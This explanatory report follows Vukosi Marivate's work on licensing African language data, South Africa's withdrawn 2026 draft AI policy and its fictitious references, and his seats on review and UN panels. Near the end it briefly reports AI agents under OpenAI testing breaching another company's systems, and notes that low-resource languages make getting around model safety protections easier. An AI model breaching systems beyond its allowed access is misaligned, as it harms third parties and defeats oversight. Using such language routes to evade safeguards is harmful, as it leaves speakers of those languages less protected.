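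Okorie has said that funders often require grantees to give up all rights in their data, and Okorie and Omino want grantees to have a choice. Funders can reasonably answer that charitable money should pay for things everyone can use, and that a restricted dataset may lead to fewer tools for the people it is meant to serve. But paying for recordings does not entitle a funder to make decisions for the people who speak the language. A funder could let speakers choose among several licences and still insist on free access for research.

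Marivate and colleagues, including NOODL's lead author, Okorie, say they chose CC BY for Swivuriso because they wanted openness, but do not say whether the funders had a view. They write that the choice also "underscores the shortcomings of standard licenses", which can weaken community ownership and do nothing to share benefits. They ask other researchers to explain how they will treat contributors fairly instead of just naming a licence.

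Open release has helped the data spread. Marivate and colleagues' download page showed 3,894 downloads in a month, though such counts can include repeat and automated visits. Users must agree not to clone or synthesise voices with the recordings. This condition protects speakers from a specific harm without charging anyone. However, it is hard to reconcile with a licence that allows use for any purpose, and a court might have to decide which term prevails.

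This is probably the better compromise for a dataset that a charity has already paid for. Free data does the most for speakers who need working tools, and licences would probably bring in little income. The case for charging is stronger when a community has data that companies cannot find elsewhere and no grant to pay for more.

### Control by a country or by a community

A country and a community can both claim data sovereignty, and their claims can conflict. A government may want data about its people kept on servers inside its borders, while the people who speak a language may want to decide what happens to recordings of it.

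A law that kept isiXhosa recordings in South Africa would not give isiXhosa speakers any control over them, because a local bank or government department could still use the recordings without asking. Under community control, speakers could send the data abroad if they liked the terms, or refuse it to a local company. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation whose work Tarkowski calls an important precursor, uses community control. Its licence is based on guardianship of the data and on returning benefits to the communities that supply it. Okorie and Marivate also write about the agency of the people who supply data, and do not ask for it to stay in one country.

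NOODL mixes the two ideas. It lets the provider set terms for users in rich countries, but it also requires users in developing countries to keep the data within that group of countries. As Tarkowski points out, China is in the group, so some of the world's largest AI companies owe nothing while a small laboratory in Portugal owes something. Staff at Lelapa AI argued for distinguishing instead between Africa and everywhere else, and Esethu adopted this rule. Under it, Chinese companies have to pay, but so does a start-up in Bolivia.

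African researchers gain a lot from data and models that cross borders. To prepare Swivuriso's reading prompts, the team translated source texts with a Meta model and sorted them by theme with GPT-4. It then trained speech models from OpenAI and Meta on the recordings. If every country kept its language data and models at home, a group in Pretoria would probably lose more than a company in California. Esethu handles this better than NOODL because it allows the data to cross borders and requires payment only from businesses outside Africa that want to profit from it.

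## What part has Marivate played in South African and international AI policy?

A licence sets the terms for using one dataset. Government policy has more influence on whether researchers can use a public broadcaster's archive, or what obligations a bank has to someone whose loan application an AI system has rejected. South Africa still has no final national policy on AI, and Marivate has advised on the effort to write one.

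### Many programmes and no strategy

*Adopting artificial intelligence for all citizens*, a February 2025 case study by Tapiwa Chiwewe and Marivate for the International Science Council, a global federation of scientific bodies, assesses South Africa's position on AI. Chiwewe is an AI specialist at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state research body. They report that a presidential commission had advised on new technologies since 2019, eight universities took part in a national Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research, and the number of tertiary AI courses had risen from two in 2017 to 54 in 2023. But they call the lack of a comprehensive national strategy, with goals, initiatives and investments, "an overriding challenge".

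The case study is more useful as an inventory than as an evaluation, because it relies heavily on government plans and has little on how well the programmes worked. Its summary lists a training programme "for 500,000 participants" among the country's achievements, but in the main text this is only a department's target. Chiwewe's employer was leading the work on recommendations for a strategy, so it had an interest in the case study's call for one. That call does not depend on the employer's interest, because the science department's own ten-year plan also called for a strategy. The case study does not discuss African languages, DSFSI's main subject.

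It also leaves out the National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework, which the communications department had published six months earlier, in August 2024. The framework was the first step towards a policy and drew 32 submissions, according to the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). The draft's reference list names 28 contributors, including Microsoft, Huawei, the Information Regulator and the University of Pretoria's Centre for Child Law, but not Marivate or DSFSI. They may still have made a submission, since the list is shorter than the department's count.

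### The draft of April 2026

Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, published the draft AI policy on 10 April 2026 and gave the public until 10 June to comment. It proposed seven new bodies:

| Body | Job |
|---|---|
| National AI Commission or Office | Coordinate policy and monitor progress |
| AI Ethics Board | Enforce ethical rules on bias, privacy and fairness |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Audit AI systems and issue certificates |
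| AI Ombudsperson | Hear challenges to decisions made with AI |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people harmed by AI where liability is unclear |
| National AI Safety Institute | Develop safety science and guidelines |
| AI-powered monitoring centre | Track the efficiency of public services |

The draft gives no cost for any of them and leaves the search for funding to its second year. It is also inconsistent about who would regulate AI. The page that proposes the AI Regulatory Authority also refers to an "AI Regulatory Council", then adds a forum to coordinate the existing regulators for communications, data protection, competition and finance. Marivate argued in 2023 for regulation by people who understand data products, but he did not say whether a new body or existing ones should do it, and the draft does not clearly settle that either.

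The draft also left other choices open. It describes four approaches to regulation (ethics first, flexible rules, economic growth and alignment with global standards) and recommends combining all four. Several later paragraphs are still labelled "OPTION". In an explanatory note, the department defended the wording as "purposefully open-ended" so that industry and specialists could help define terms. That is a fair way to begin a consultation, but respondents cannot easily object to rules that have not been proposed. The schedule had also slipped, since the draft planned for a final policy in the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days before the draft was published.

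The draft takes two positions on data sovereignty. It recommends partnering with international cloud providers and using computing capacity abroad, partly to spare the local electricity supply. It then sets out "a contrary view" that foreign infrastructure puts sensitive data at risk, and calls for local data centres and less dependence on American and Chinese hardware. A government could do both by keeping health records at home and renting foreign computers for less sensitive work. The draft promises rules for data crossing borders but does not yet sort data by sensitivity.

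It also aims to prevent "colonial-era data extraction practices", which sounds close to the argument that Okorie and Marivate made about African language data, but its remedies are different and deal mainly with national control, public procurement and transfers abroad. The payments the draft proposes for building up data go to public institutions, and it contains nothing about licences that return a share to the speakers who supplied recordings.

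One sentence could even work against those speakers. It says that "local personal data" has commercial value and must therefore be treated as a public good. But the draft also calls for strict enforcement of POPIA, the data protection act, which limits the purposes personal data can be used for and how it is stored. A recording of an identifiable person's voice cannot be subject to those limits and also freely available to everyone.

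The language proposals are closer to DSFSI's daily work. The draft supports real-time translation across the 12 official languages (the eleven written ones and South African Sign Language) and research on models for underserved African languages. It would also make it "reasonably easy" for developers to use material held by public broadcasters. Researchers who had asked the public broadcaster for data and been asked for a licensing agreement would have welcomed this, but the draft requires that access not burden the broadcasters and leaves open whether they may charge. It also proposes that the law distinguish academic text and data mining from web scraping by AI developers. DSFSI's early collection of headlines from Facebook would be hard to classify, since the group scraped them for research.

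### The invented references

News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were made up. One cited an "AI Policy Journal" that the reporters could not find. Others cited real journals, and editors at two of these confirmed they had never published the articles. The department replied that it was looking into "minor referencing discrepancies" and said these did not affect the draft's substance or integrity.

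Malatsi soon took the opposite view. The minister withdrew the draft on 26 April, saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). He thought someone had most likely included AI-generated citations without checking them.

The department's first reply was partly right, because deleting the five fictitious articles that News24 listed would leave every argument in the draft unchanged. None of the draft's 24 footnotes cites those articles, and nearly all the footnotes support definitions of terms such as machine learning. But the proposals for seven new bodies, the most expensive part of the policy, have no footnotes, so a reader cannot trace the evidence for them. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University who helped News24 check the list, expected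 doubts to spread to "the credibility of the entire document".

Officials later told Parliament's communications committee that undeclared AI use, weak checks and skills gaps in the department were to blame. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that the director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish as background material. This is hard to accept as a full explanation because four of the five titles that News24 listed mention South Africa, which would be strange in a Chilean bibliography. An AI tool might have added them during translation or drafting, but then the Chilean document was not their source.

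Malatsi's own account in September was simpler. Whitehead (2026), in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, took the minister's words for a headline.

### Marivate and the review panel

Marivate joined the process after the withdrawal. Malatsi appointed a seven-member review panel with effect from 1 May 2026, according to CSIR, and told MPs about it while presenting the department's budget that month, as TechCentral reported. Its members are:

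- Benjamin Rosman (chair), an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand
- Vukosi Marivate
- Alison Gillwald, of the think tank Research ICT Africa and the University of Cape Town
- Heather Irvine, co-head of the technology practice at the law firm Bowmans
- Tshepo Feela, a member of the National Planning Commission
- Jabu Mtsweni, head of CSIR's cyber and information security centre
- Lufuno Tshikalange, an advocate

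The panel advises the minister and does not write the policy. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy*, lists five tasks:

1. Assess the positions and evidence in the withdrawn draft, and how well they fit international practice and the government's stated priorities.
2. Identify sections to revise, expand or remove, with reasons.
3. Recommend verified sources to replace the fictitious ones and strengthen the evidence.
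4. Give written opinions on questions from the minister.
5. Review the new draft and an accompanying discussion document, and give a final opinion on whether they reflect the panel's recommendations.

Malatsi receives the recommendations, and a team in the department redrafts the text. The department also supplies the document setting out the government's priorities for the review. Marivate and the other members can therefore recommend changes, such as dropping the insurance fund, but cannot make them. The fifth task gives them some leverage, because a minister would find it awkward to publish a policy that the government's own experts had rejected. That leverage depends on the public learning what the experts thought, and none of the five tasks requires the minister to publish their opinion.

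South African press coverage up to 4 December 2026 appears to contain no statement by Marivate about the draft or the redraft. Rosman, the panel's chair, has been the one speaking publicly. In November, Rosman expected AI to cost "ridiculous numbers of jobs" and said that the policy could not yet fully deal with this, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair*. Marivate may share this view, but sitting on the same panel is not evidence of that.

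Marivate's earlier work suggests he might ask, for example, where data come from and who maintains a model after launch. His appointment also puts into practice one of his 2023 recommendations, that public bodies consult data scientists about more than privacy. The same paper warned that experts might let private incentives shape the rules, a risk that applies to Marivate too. The withdrawn draft promised research money for African language models, grants for start-ups and legal exemptions that would let the government buy from them directly. If those proposals survive, both DSFSI and Lelapa AI, the company Marivate co-founded, could benefit. That would hardly justify leaving out someone who knows the field, but it is a reason for members to declare their interests publicly.

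### Objections to the process

When the department appeared before the communications committee on 26 May, MPs complained that its presentation focused on remedies and skipped what had gone wrong. ITWeb reports that they also questioned the panel's cost, its composition and how the minister had selected it. Some would have preferred a colloquium with many more participants. MPs also worried that the two officials the department had suspended might become scapegoats.

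The complaint about selection has some basis. Rosman told MyBroadband that Malatsi had chosen the members and contacted them personally (*Dream team to fix AI policy blunder in South Africa*). Ministers often pick their own advisers, and the members have relevant expertise, but it is generous to call the panel "independent" when the minister chose its members and set its terms. Judging by their affiliations, none of them represents trade unions, or the patients and borrowers about whom AI systems will make decisions. The department answered that a small group of experts would make the policy credible and that it had to move fast to avoid a long period without one. Public comment on the new draft could bring in the missing groups, but only after the main choices have been made.

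The African National Congress (ANC), a rival of Malatsi's Democratic Alliance, blamed the minister more directly. In its *Statement on Minister Malatsi's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the party objected to using tools known for inventing sources for important policy work, and demanded a full account of who had drafted and checked the document. Malatsi admitted a "massive oversight" but maintained that much of the draft's content had not faced significant challenge, according to Polity's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026).

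This defence is weak. The draft was open for comment for only 16 of the planned 60 or so days, and organisations usually submit detailed objections near the deadline. The invented references also drew most of the attention. The contradictions over personal data and regulators would probably have been criticised if the consultation had run to its planned end. In *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy*, Malisa-van der Walt (2026) argued in August that the new version would have to win back public trust, and better references alone are unlikely to do that.

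### A timetable that keeps moving

In May, the department planned to take the new draft to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. Malatsi hoped to have a final policy by the end of the financial year in March 2027. Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that by September the target for the draft itself had moved to March.

van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, gave more detail at the end of October. Cabinet was due to receive the draft by March 2027, with public comment only afterwards, and the policy team was working to a deadline of 30 November. If Cabinet takes until the end of March and the public again gets about 60 days, comments will close around the end of May 2027. The final policy would then come later still, almost three years after the framework.

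In late November, officials told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft of South Africa's AI policy (TechCentral, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*, 2026; Whitehead, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, 2026). At the time, the committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, which could create enforceable duties that a policy alone cannot. The withdrawn draft treated policy as the foundation for any later legislation, so MPs who want an act must now either wait for a redraft they have not seen or start without it.

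The refusal to brief MPs leaves outsiders unable to judge what Marivate and the others have changed, though it does not mean that the panel has stopped work or that its advice is poor. Rosman discussed the redraft again in TechCentral's *Benjamin Rosman on SA's AI policy, jobs and rogue AI* (2026), published on 4 December, before Cabinet had made its decision.

### Work for the African Union and the United Nations

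Marivate has also served as an expert on a white paper about AI from the African Union Development Agency (AUDA-NEPAD), which coordinates development projects across the continent. The white paper contains advice on regulating and adopting AI, but does not bind member states. It is separate from the Smart Africa initiative's *Artificial Intelligence for Africa Blueprint*, which Chiwewe and Marivate mention in their case study because South Africa helped to develop it. The white paper's positions are the agency's, and Marivate's involvement as an expert is not enough to attribute any of them to him.

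Marivate's more prominent role is on the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed him and 39 others from more than 2,600 applicants. Members serve in a personal capacity, so Marivate does not represent South Africa or the University of Pretoria. UNRIC's *AI explained* describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The panel assesses evidence on the opportunities and risks of AI, and governments decide what to do with it.

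Marivate's published remarks about his role on the UN panel are brief. In the University of Pretoria's *UP's Prof Vukosi Marivate appointed to UN Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026), which the university paid for, he said he looked forward to sharing "experiences and perspectives from across the African continent" and to learning from other members. BusinessTech summarised an interview in which he explained why African data, languages and social conditions should shape the global discussion of AI. Neither article gives a specific proposal for the panel.

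The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, ahead of a meeting of governments in Geneva. It covers seven areas, including AI science, the economy, human rights and child safety. A comprehensive report is due in 2027. The United Nations (2026) said that governments were making decisions with conflicting evidence and perspectives that "do not necessarily reflect local realities". Members from under-studied regions could help with this, but they cannot fill the gap by themselves because the panel can only assess research that has already been done.

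Its first thematic brief, in September, dealt with AI agents that OpenAI was testing when they breached another company's systems, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). A later brief, on helping countries build AI capacity, is much closer to Marivate's field. The UN Innovation Network's November summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, reports large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages. In some low-resource languages, users can also get around a model's safety protections more easily. A government that tests a system only in English could therefore approve one that is less useful and less safe for many of its citizens.

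The brief recommends no single route to AI capacity and does not expect every country to build frontier models. It suggests that countries can check AI systems themselves using test sets developed with native speakers. DSFSI and its partners have done similar work for years, including correcting the Sepedi and Xitsonga portions of the FLORES translation test. Marivate may have influenced this suggestion, but many researchers outside Africa have reached the same conclusion, and the summary does not identify who drafted the brief.
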